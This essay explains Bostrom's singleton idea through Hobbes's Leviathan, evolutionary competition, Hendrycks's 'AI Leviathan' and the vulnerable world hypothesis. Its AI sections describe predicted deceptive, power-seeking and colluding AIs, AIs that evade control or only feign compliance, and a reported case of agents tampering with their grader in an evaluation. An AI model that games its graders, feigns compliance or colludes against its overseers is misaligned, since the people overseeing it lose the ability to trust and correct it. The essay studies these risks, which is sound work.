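# The Singleton and Global Surveillance as a Technologically Enforced Leviathan

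## The singleton and Hobbes's Leviathan

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government with no rivals would be one, and so would a machine too powerful for anyone to overrule. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He thought an intelligent species that can solve its global coordination problems might develop very differently from one that cannot, and he wanted a single term for all the arrangements that would let a species solve them.

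The idea extends an argument that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that people who live without a government have good reason to fear and attack one another, and that only a sovereign strong enough to overawe them all can keep the peace. He named this sovereign after the sea monster in the Book of Job. Some present-day philosophers apply similar reasoning to the whole planet. They worry about states and individuals with technologies that could end civilization, and they suggest that only a single authority, perhaps enforced by AI and backed by universal surveillance, could restrain everyone. Their critics worry more about the authority itself than about the states and individuals it would restrain.

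### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes published *Leviathan* after a decade in which England had fought a civil war, executed its king and abolished the monarchy. He wanted to find principles for a state that would not collapse from within. To find them, he imagined people with no government, a condition later writers call the state of nature, and worked out what they would do.

1. People are roughly equal in the way that matters. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining forces with others. Nobody is safe through strength alone.
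2. Equal ability produces equal hope. Two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house has to expect that others will come together and take it.
3. So each person has reason to distrust the rest. Hobbes's word for this is "diffidence". It affects even people with modest wants, because a few others enjoy conquest for its own sake, and someone who only ever defends will not hold out against them for long.
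4. Given this distrust, the most reasonable protection is to strike first, and to go on mastering other people until nobody is left who is strong enough to be a danger.

The result is a war "of every man against every man". Hobbes used "war" to mean a lasting tendency to fight, even when no one is fighting, and compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days. While such a war lasts, people cannot count on keeping what they produce, so they have little reason to farm, build or trade, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

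That famous line probably exaggerates. Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, points out that Hobbes allowed for families, alliances and even binding agreements in the state of nature. On this reading, people can cooperate without a government, but their cooperation is precarious because neither side can be sure the other will keep its word. This makes the argument less dramatic and easier to apply to states, which do sometimes cooperate.

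Hobbes argued that people who fear death have reason to seek peace, and to give up their right to do whatever they like provided that others give up theirs too, since anyone who disarms alone becomes prey. Promises are not enough, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Everyone must therefore agree with everyone else to hand their power to one man or one assembly, which punishes those who break the peace. Hobbes called the result a "mortal god". Once it exists, keeping the peace is safe and therefore rational.

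Hobbes also considered weaker substitutes and rejected them. A small alliance will not do, because a slight addition to the enemy's numbers can tip the balance. A large crowd without common direction quarrels over how to use its strength. People who unite against a common enemy fall out once they have beaten him. Hobbes concluded that the power must be permanent, undivided and unlimited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains his argument against limits. If the sovereign's power had limits, someone would have to judge whether the sovereign had overstepped them, and that judge would then be the real sovereign, or would need a further judge, and so on without end.

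Scholars still disagree about what goes wrong in the state of nature. People may be shortsighted, or they may be rational but caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. Or the trouble may come from passions such as pride and spite, perhaps in only a few people. The answer affects what kind of authority would help. Rational parties in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome an authority, which would only have to enforce their agreements. An authority facing a violent few would have to find and stop people who did not welcome it. Modern arguments for a singleton draw on both the prisoner's dilemma and the danger from a violent few.

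### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom's definition gives the agency at the top two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition specifies only what the agency can do, not who it is, how it came to power or whether it rules well.

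A singleton's domain need not be the whole universe, so many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect each other. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

A democratic world republic could fit this definition of a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine, friendly or not, would fit it if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also lists a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world.

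His more surprising examples have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those values and everyone who held them would count as an "agency" in his broad sense. Another example is a moral code that tells its followers to favor other followers. If enough people adopted it and could monitor each other's compliance well enough, the holdouts would find it in their own interest to join. Once the code had spread to everyone, it would also be a singleton, provided it was detailed enough to coordinate what the world does. This example is perhaps the furthest from Hobbes, since nobody hands power to a sovereign, but it still depends on monitoring and enforcement.

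An ordinary world government is therefore only one type of singleton. A singleton also need not manage daily life. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, in which many people pursue their own goals, and notes that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed. He warns against assuming that it would be as rigid and prone to expand as large human bureaucracies, though he grants that some singletons would be.

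All of them can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples are arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, the seizure of vast resources by whoever first gains a decisive technological lead, and evolutionary competition that pushes a population toward a terrible outcome. He uses "coordination problem" to mean roughly what Hobbes had in mind, a situation that all the parties would like to escape but none can escape alone.

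Bostrom separates the concept from a prediction, which he calls the singleton hypothesis:

> *The singleton hypothesis:* Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton.

Bostrom calls the truth of the singleton hypothesis an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". He cites the long movement from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organizations. He adds that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to build, and that one group might gain such a lead in a key technology that it could stop everyone else from catching up. However, he also notes that wider use of cryptography could make centralized control harder. He does not calculate a probability from these considerations. The historical trend is some evidence that political units will keep growing, but it cannot show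 that the last step, from several great powers to one, resembles the earlier ones. Bostrom also says that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral".

### How far the analogy holds

Hobbes never extended his argument to a world government. He saw that kings have no common power above them, and described them as gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, keeping forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors, in "a posture of war". But he thought this war was bearable because each king still protects the work of his own subjects, who are spared the misery of people without any government. Individuals thus have less reason to want a global leviathan than they had to want a national one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) credits Hobbes with first stating the view that a world state is unnecessary, and adds that he considered leagues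 between states lawful and useful for as long as they last.

Sætra thinks Hobbes's premises support a broader conclusion than Hobbes drew. If the point of government is to keep individuals safe, then states have no value of their own, and people should prefer whatever political unit protects them best. The usual objection is that states are not like individuals. The political theorist Charles Beitz, for instance, argued that states are less equal in power than people are, and that the strongest states are not vulnerable in the way a sleeping man is. Sætra replies that nuclear weapons can now destroy an entire state suddenly, and that the people who decide for states are individuals, whom an assassin can kill.

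The reply about assassins seems weak, since enemies could poison a king in 1651 too and Hobbes still thought the king's subjects tolerably safe. The reply about nuclear weapons is much better. Hobbes thought war between states bearable because kings still protected their subjects' industry, and a king who cannot stop a missile no longer does. But only a few states have such weapons. Hobbes's premise of equality would fully apply again if small groups could cause destruction on that scale. This possibility underlies Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. The policing would be mainly preventive, which means monitoring people and intercepting them before they carry out a prohibited act instead of punishing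 them afterwards.

So technology may have strengthened the case for a global sovereign since Hobbes's time. But several things that made his sovereign tolerable would be missing at the global level.

Hobbes's theory assumes a world outside the commonwealth. A subject whom the sovereign banishes is no longer a subject, and a prisoner of war may submit to his captor in exchange for his life, and then owes the captor obedience. More generally, the duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign's power to protect, and when protection fails people may look for it under "their own, or in anothers sword". A singleton leaves people no other sovereign to turn to and nowhere to be banished to. Bostrom makes a similar point about how bad systems are corrected. When a single state adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and better-run societies offer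 a model for reformers. In a bad singleton these mechanisms "would not operate", although a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself to reduce the danger.

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant raised a related worry in the eighteenth century, that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". He also feared that the despotism would finally collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government extends its range. If machines could apply the law everywhere at little cost, they would remove this weakness, and the despotism would remain.

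Hobbes's state depended on people to enforce its rule. He described it as an "artificial man" and compared it to a clockwork automaton, but its parts were human. Magistrates were its joints, and the wealth of its members was its strength. Abraham Bosse's frontispiece for *Leviathan* shows the sovereign as a giant whose torso and arms consist of over three hundred people. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, takes this to mean that the ruler's power comes from the consent of the governed. The image also illustrates a practical constraint, which is that the sovereign has to act through other people. Hobbes conceded that a soldier may in many cases refuse to fight without injustice, and he made allowance for "naturall timorousnesse". He also thought it impossible to regulate everything people do and say, and he located much of their liberty in whatever the law did not cover.

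Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could do the work of soldiers, police officers and informers. A ruler with such machines would no longer need hundreds of thousands of people to keep obeying, and neither would a machine that ruled in its own right. Subjects would keep the right Hobbes always left them, to resist someone who comes to kill them, but it would be of very little use.

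Hobbes expected sovereigns to fall, even if their makers intended them to last forever, because foreign war can destroy them and they contain the seeds of internal discord from the start. A singleton has no foreign wars and, by definition, can suppress internal threats. Bostrom accepts that one "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies develop in the right way. Writers on the subject call this lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely to change. According to *what is lock in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the physicist Jess Riedel bases his definition directly on Bostrom's concept. If an AGI singleton's values do not change over time, they are locked in. Critics most fear stable totalitarianism, in which a regime would try to control the whole of its subjects' lives,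 private as well as public, for many centuries or indefinitely.

Hobbes believed that almost any government is better than civil war. That was easier to believe when even the worst sovereign would eventually die and had neighboring states. The case for a singleton depends on whether states and individuals could avoid catastrophe by some lesser means. It also depends on whether anyone could undo a singleton that turned out badly.

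## Theory: why only a single authority could end competition

The most ambitious argument for a singleton concerns a slower danger than the sudden violence Hobbes feared, one that could ruin a civilization even without war. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that competition among intelligent beings might gradually eliminate everything that makes their lives worth living, and that if so, only a singleton could stop it.

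He argued against the comfortable belief that evolution, having produced minds, language and science, will go on producing good things. Past progress is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose that life dies out early on 99.9% of the planets where it begins. Anyone able to study the question would still live on one of the planets where it survived, and would look back on a long run of progress. Even if progress so far was close to inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last.

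### How worthwhile lives could lose out

Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. Both are easiest to imagine with "uploads", which are human minds that have been copied into computers and could copy themselves again almost instantly.

In one scenario, uploads begin to rent mental skills. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts hires an arithmetic module, and later hires modules for language and even for decisions about its own life. Some uploads still do these things for themselves, but they are less efficient and fall behind. Eventually the economy may consist of specialized modules trading with one another, with nothing left that resembles a whole human mind. If none of the modules or their combinations is conscious, the society is rich and technologically advanced but, in a sense, uninhabited. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be there to enjoy the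 wealth, not because machines would have replaced biological humans.

In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humor, love, games and art come from dispositions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the fittest might be those who accept "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" to improve some measure of output very slightly.

Competition has been fierce for two centuries, yet people have become richer and gained more leisure. Bostrom thinks this happened because two things limit human population growth. Most people do not want as many children as they could have (few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can, though it would probably maximize their offspring), and children take about 15 years to mature. Copies of uploads would need no time to mature. Selection would also reduce the reluctance to reproduce, since uploads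 that wanted many copies would make up a growing share of the population. Their numbers could then double every few days. Even a civilization spreading through space at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially, while copying is exponential, so average income would fall toward subsistence and hobbies would be hard to keep up.

Another reply is that art and play may survive as display. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and a poem may do something similar for a poet. Bostrom grants this but doubts that it offers much protection. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Advanced beings might also hire auditors to inspect one another directly instead of relying on display, much as lenders today read bank statements. Some displays are also worthless or harmful, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest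 competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that stay conscious and do some things for their own sake. Rivals that care only about growth, called maximizers here, could outcompete them in two senses. They could drive the eudaemonic agents extinct by taking their resources, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking. Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property forever. Even if it could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the maximizers would have used up space, matter and energy that could have supported better lives. That judgment depends on how much one cares about good lives that never come to exist. Someone who cares mainly about the survivors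 might find a small, secure minority tolerable.

### Why a local remedy fails

Bostrom sees only two possible remedies. The eudaemonic agents could prevent maximizers from arising or change the rules so that being a maximizer is no longer an advantage.

Among digital beings, new kinds of mind can arise from copying errors, from modules combining in unexpected ways, and from individuals changing as they grow and learn. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfect, but blocking the other changes as well might require a society to ban experiment and stay as it is, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. It would also be too late, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and make thousands of copies of themselves, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical.

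Changing the incentives is more promising. Laws and institutions already help determine who prospers, so lawmakers could adjust them deliberately. Banning the outsourcing of mental functions would eliminate its benefits along with its dangers. Taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds would let outsourcing continue where it is most useful. Maximizers could still exist, and some might be very useful to everyone else.

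Bostrom doubts that voluntary payments from people who value eudaemonic lives, without any tax, would be enough to sustain them. Maximizers might become strong enough to rob everyone else, openly or by influencing legislation, and the eudaemonic agents' own values might drift over long periods. Voluntary payment also has a free-rider problem, because a million people might all want eudaemonic life to continue, yet each might reasonably decide that their own contribution makes no difference.

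A small calculation shows how such a tax would work. Suppose that maximizers increase by 3% a generation and everyone else by 2%, and that maximizers start as 1% of the population, or one for every 99 others. Each generation multiplies this ratio by 1.03/1.02, or about 1.0098. The groups are equal after n generations, where

(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^n = 1

n = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 471

After another 471 generations, maximizers are 99% of the population. If there is room for everybody, the others' numbers need not fall, and will have grown more than 11,000-fold by the time they are half of the population. If resources run out first, the others may well die out. With human generations of 25 years, 471 generations take nearly 12,000 years, but uploads that produced a generation every day would need less than 16 months. A smaller gap in growth rates only slows the process. If the others grew by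 2.9%, maximizers would reach half of the population after about 4,700 generations.

Now suppose a government takes just under 1% of the maximizers' holdings each generation and spends the money on something that does not add to growth, such as the arts. The maximizers' growth falls to 2%, so the ratio stays at one to 99 and the takeover stops.

But suppose that the world contains two states of equal size, and that only one of them levies the tax.

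| Generation | Taxing state's share of the world | Maximizers' share of the refusing state | Maximizers' share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 471 | 34% | 50% | 34% |
| 942 | 1% | 99% | 98% |

Maximizers never exceed 1% inside the taxing state, but the state shrinks from half of the world to a hundredth of it. Worldwide, maximizers reach half after about 542 generations with the tax and 471 without it, a delay of 71 generations.

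This is why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. When a state suppresses selection among its own citizens, selection continues among states. The taxing state could avoid falling behind by spending the revenue on growth, but then it would itself become a maximizer. It might also foresee its decline and drop the tax well before a rival overruns it. A singleton has no rivals, so it can keep a policy that slows its growth somewhat.

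Bostrom assumes the example's most important premise, that maximizers always have an advantage. He says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve it, and he argues only for what would follow if it were true.

He also asks what would happen if the two kinds of agent fought over resources. The eudaemonic agents might not lose, because coalitions would probably include both kinds. If advanced beings could bind themselves to an alliance permanently, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning one and be safe from then on. But a permanent alliance that has no rivals and enforces basic laws on its members is a kind of singleton, reached by a more wasteful and dangerous route.

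### The race for space and other races

The economist Robin Hanson had already described a similar process for space colonization in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a paper mainly about whether aliens could have colonized our part of the universe and left it looking as empty as it does. In his model, colonists land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and then launch "seeds" toward other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so the first to arrive keeps it. Colonists' values vary, and each colony is free to act independently. Eventually, the colonists at the frontier are those whose ancestors did whatever it took to stay there.

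The number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver safely to the next region is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after it has built a launching site, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. If G were above 1 at the frontier, the colonists there would be multiplying. Some of them could then accept slightly slower growth in exchange for leaving earlier or flying farther, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This goes on until the frontier is moving at the highest speed that still keeps G at 1. At that speed, only one of all the seeds that a colony launches survives, on average, to found another colony. Any frontier colony that spent its surplus on something other than expansion would drop behind.

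Even in Hanson's model, the colonists do not use up everything, because they pass over resources that cannot support rapid growth. He compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". He also admits that he has hardly considered slower waves of colonists with different values, who might follow the first wave and use what it left. Bostrom reasonably cites the model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton, but the lack of property rights is an assumption of the model, not a result. Hanson made that assumption because seeds traveling at a large fraction of the speed of light would be very hard to police.

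A singleton would have the same difficulty. Bostrom suggests that it could give every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass this desire on to any descendants. It could also postpone large-scale colonization until it had the technology to do this reliably. On this view, a singleton would have to exist before independent colonists left, because it might never catch them afterward.

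Arms races have a similar structure and move much faster. A state that stops arming may lose to one that continues, so both continue. Bostrom notes that they bear the cost even if war never comes. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, points out that competitors can also become willing to skimp on safety to improve their odds of winning.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, imagines wartime leaders who believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. They also believe that they will certainly lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. Leaders who regard the war as a fight for survival may rationally accept that 10% risk. The enemy's leaders can reason the same way. If both sides go ahead and the two risks are independent, the chance that at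 least one side loses control is 19%.

One danger is that whoever first gains a decisive technological lead will seize vast resources. This is a less obvious argument for a singleton, because that group might well become one itself. Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand could have divided the benefits more fairly.

### Other ways to end competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines whether only a single authority could end competition. The paper defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

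He thinks this has happened at least once. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

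Modern countries seem to have more freedom to keep inefficient policies. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and they do not collapse as a result. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. Incomes are now far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out inefficient institutions. Neither condition is likely to last if growth eventually meets physical limits.

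He names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future:

- *World government.* A government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants to go.
- *Strong multilateral coordination.* States or other actors could agree to avoid such practices and enforce the agreement among themselves.
- *Strong defensive advantage.* If defense were much easier than attack, a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

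World government could come about by agreement or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi notes that a similar jump might take some country from 15% to, say, 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world government would also have to last. One that dissolved into competing states after a million years would have lasted for only a small part of the time the Earth can support life.

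Multilateral coordination has a better record, at least on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for starting positions and moved one place along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. States have also cooperated without a common government, for example to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

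Rival states have a harder problem than fishers, because they often cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid fighting by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources, but the resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand more. Assadi discusses some possible remedies. Countries could place large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they cheated, or rivals could jointly build machines that enforce a treaty automatically.

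Each side would then have to trust a machine that its rival had helped to build. Assadi illustrates the risk with a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The software had to look legitimate to expert readers but accept fake warheads as real. The winner's program changed the number of bytes it analyzed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed the test. A state with software like this could dismantle fakes and keep its weapons. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because a neural network may understand its own workings no better than people understand their brains.

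His example of defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might offer similar protection in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Colonists with unpopular values might compete as hard as everyone else until they were safe, and only then begin to live as they wished. This is a problem for Hanson's picture if their values survive the wait. A defensive advantage would also help the taxing state in the example above, which would still shrink to 1% of the world, but whose neighbor could not take what it had.

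These cases weaken the claim that only a single authority could end competition, but less than they seem to. Bostrom counts even a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so multilateral coordination strong enough to permanently stop all dangerous competition would probably qualify. The ozone agreement would not, since it covers one problem and cannot suppress challengers. Much of the disagreement about coordination is therefore about what counts as a singleton. Defensive advantage is the real exception, because it would let communities escape competition without a common authority. It would only partly address Bostrom's concern, since maximizers could still take everything that nobody yet owned.

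Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi does not supply numbers. If someone gives each condition a 30% chance, assuming the earlier ones fail, the bound is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. To bring it below 1%, that person would have to give each condition a chance of nearly 80%, or be almost certain of one of them. Assadi also multiplies the bound by the chance that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 20%, the 34% bound falls to about 27%.

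The bound holds only if competition is sure to determine the future when all three conditions fail. Someone who thinks it would have a 50% chance of doing so should halve the figure. Assadi's definition also leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad, so the bound is not the probability of a disaster. But he seems to establish his main claim, that one needs quite confident beliefs about the distant future to dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary one.

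Assadi is much less sure that anyone should act on it. If competition is powerful enough to shape history against everyone's wishes, deliberate efforts by today's leaders may not change much, and they might make other things worse. Moving toward a world government raises the risk of global tyranny, which might be much more stable than national tyranny. Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising. Bostrom makes a similar concession at the end of his argument. He says that even if only a singleton could prevent the worst, what policies make sense now is a separate question, since a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

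### An AI Leviathan

Hendrycks applies the evolutionary argument to AI. Natural selection needs only a population whose members vary, retain features across generations, and differ in how well they spread. AI systems already meet these conditions, and companies and armies will copy whichever systems perform best. An AI told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the less scrupulous system will tend to do better. Hendrycks expects the most influential AIs to become deceptive, power-seeking and indifferent to humans. Giving each AI a good goal would not be enough, because agents with acceptable goals can still produce an outcome that none of them wants, as fishers do when they empty a sea.

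One of Hendrycks's proposed remedies is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs, with human help, that would restrain any AI that tried to dominate the rest. He takes the idea from what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. The strongest male rules among capuchin monkeys, but humans can band together against a bully, and their weapons make even the weak dangerous to the strong. In Hendrycks's version, AIs with different goals would delegate power to the coalition in exchange for protection and order. He urges developers to build the technical means for such cooperation early, citing the internet, which engineers have had to keep patching because its designers left security for later.

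Such a coalition need not be a singleton, but it would become one if it lasted and no outsider could challenge it. Hobbes gave his sovereign unlimited power, whereas this Leviathan depends on no member having too much power.

Hendrycks lists several dangers:

- *Concentrated power.* The coalition fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined. Wealth and power among humans are often extremely unequal, and they might be among AIs too. Weapons that would work against a robust AI might also be hard to find.
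- *Collusion.* AIs that have learned to cooperate with one another could cooperate against humans.
- *Systemic failure.* A coalition replaces the risk from a single powerful agent with the risk that the whole system fails. He thinks it plausible that this is still the smaller risk.

To prevent collusion, Hendrycks wants the coalition to remain dependent on humans, in something like the symbiosis between corals and the algae that live inside them. But he acknowledges that humans would have little to offer advanced AIs. Developers could design AIs that function properly only when humans are doing well, but this would make them less efficient, and he expects evolutionary pressure to eventually favor AIs that get around the restriction. The competition that the Leviathan is meant to end could therefore return within the coalition.

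His critics mostly attack the premise that AIs will become selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that it does so only marginally. Engineers introduce most changes deliberately, borrow ideas from competing systems, and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the breeding of dogs and cattle, since engineers can also select for obedience and docility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and concludes that people need not worry about AIs wanting to dominate them, because users select AIs for usefulness, which makes the AIs submissive and even sycophantic.

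The comparison with breeding is a good objection to the claim that selection must produce selfish machines, but it is less reassuring about competition. Breeders get what they select for, and a government in an arms race will select for victory. Breeders must also be able to recognize the trait they want. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports a recent failure of this kind, in which about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Sycophancy is a milder form of the same fault, since an AI can please people without serving their interests.

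Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. They set aside a separate argument for power-seeking AI, that an AI might seek power and self-preservation even without natural selection because both are useful for almost any goal. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry answers that this argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

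Other replies concern symbiosis, which Hendrycks thought would be very hard to maintain. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract in which AIs would have legal personhood, pay taxes and bear liability. It claims the arrangement would be stable because digital minds depend on human society for power grids, supply chains and legal institutions. That may be true for a time, but robots could eventually run the power grids.

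Lo and Zhao model this dependence mathematically and find that it is not enough on its own. In their model, an AI that serves humans gives something up to do so, while the benefits of a thriving human population go to all AIs, including those that contribute nothing. Serving humans is therefore worthwhile for an AI only if humans reward the particular AIs that do it. This can happen because AIs of the same lineage share software and hardware and may all fail at once. If humans then restore the helpful lineages first, helpfulness works like insurance, because what a lineage gives up in normal times saves it after a disaster.

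For this to work, humans must be able to tell helpful AIs from the rest with some minimum accuracy, and the AIs must not be too good at restoring themselves. But AIs may learn to recover without human help, and humans may stop checking because those who check share the benefits with those who do not. Outright control can also fail. Penalties that are too weak do not deter selfish AIs, and when humans judge imperfectly, penalties that are too strong favor AIs that evade control or only appear to comply. When control succeeds in the model, its effect gradually wears off after the restrictions end, unless humans keep rewarding the behavior they want.

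## Theory and calculation: the case for preventive surveillance

A single invention might ruin a civilization in a week, whereas competition usually takes many generations. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which Bostrom published fourteen years after he defined the singleton, compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put one back. Each ball is a possible invention, including ideas and ways of organizing people. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since technology policy has not been especially careful.

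Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out for a walk. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's alternative scenario, which he calls "easy nukes", anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

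Szilard would have had no good options. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If he had convinced President Roosevelt and the government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The police could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries, and no civilization can do without metal. In the optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities, people flee the rest, and the state keeps order with informers, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, society falls apart until nobody can build a bomb any more.

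### What the hypothesis claims

In terms of the urn, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that at least one of the balls is black. The exact version has two conditions. Devastation becomes extremely likely at some point if technology keeps advancing and civilization does not move far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for today's world order, which has three features:

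- *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- *Limited global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when they touch on states' vital security interests.
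- *Diverse motives.* Many people and states pursue money, power or status. A few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, it is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by 15% at most, and only for a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to define a disaster just bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He presumes that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions.

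The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because people might leave the default condition in time. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring it about. How easy it has to be depends on how much harm each act does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

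In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have a strong incentive to do enormous damage. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, so neither had much to gain from attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Each side would then have had to fear that the other was about to strike, and even leaders with ordinary motives would have had a strong incentive to attack first.

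A Type-2b vulnerability arises when many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the total is devastating. Greenhouse gas emissions follow this pattern. They would threaten civilization in a "worse global warming" scenario, where the climate is several times as sensitive as it is now and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

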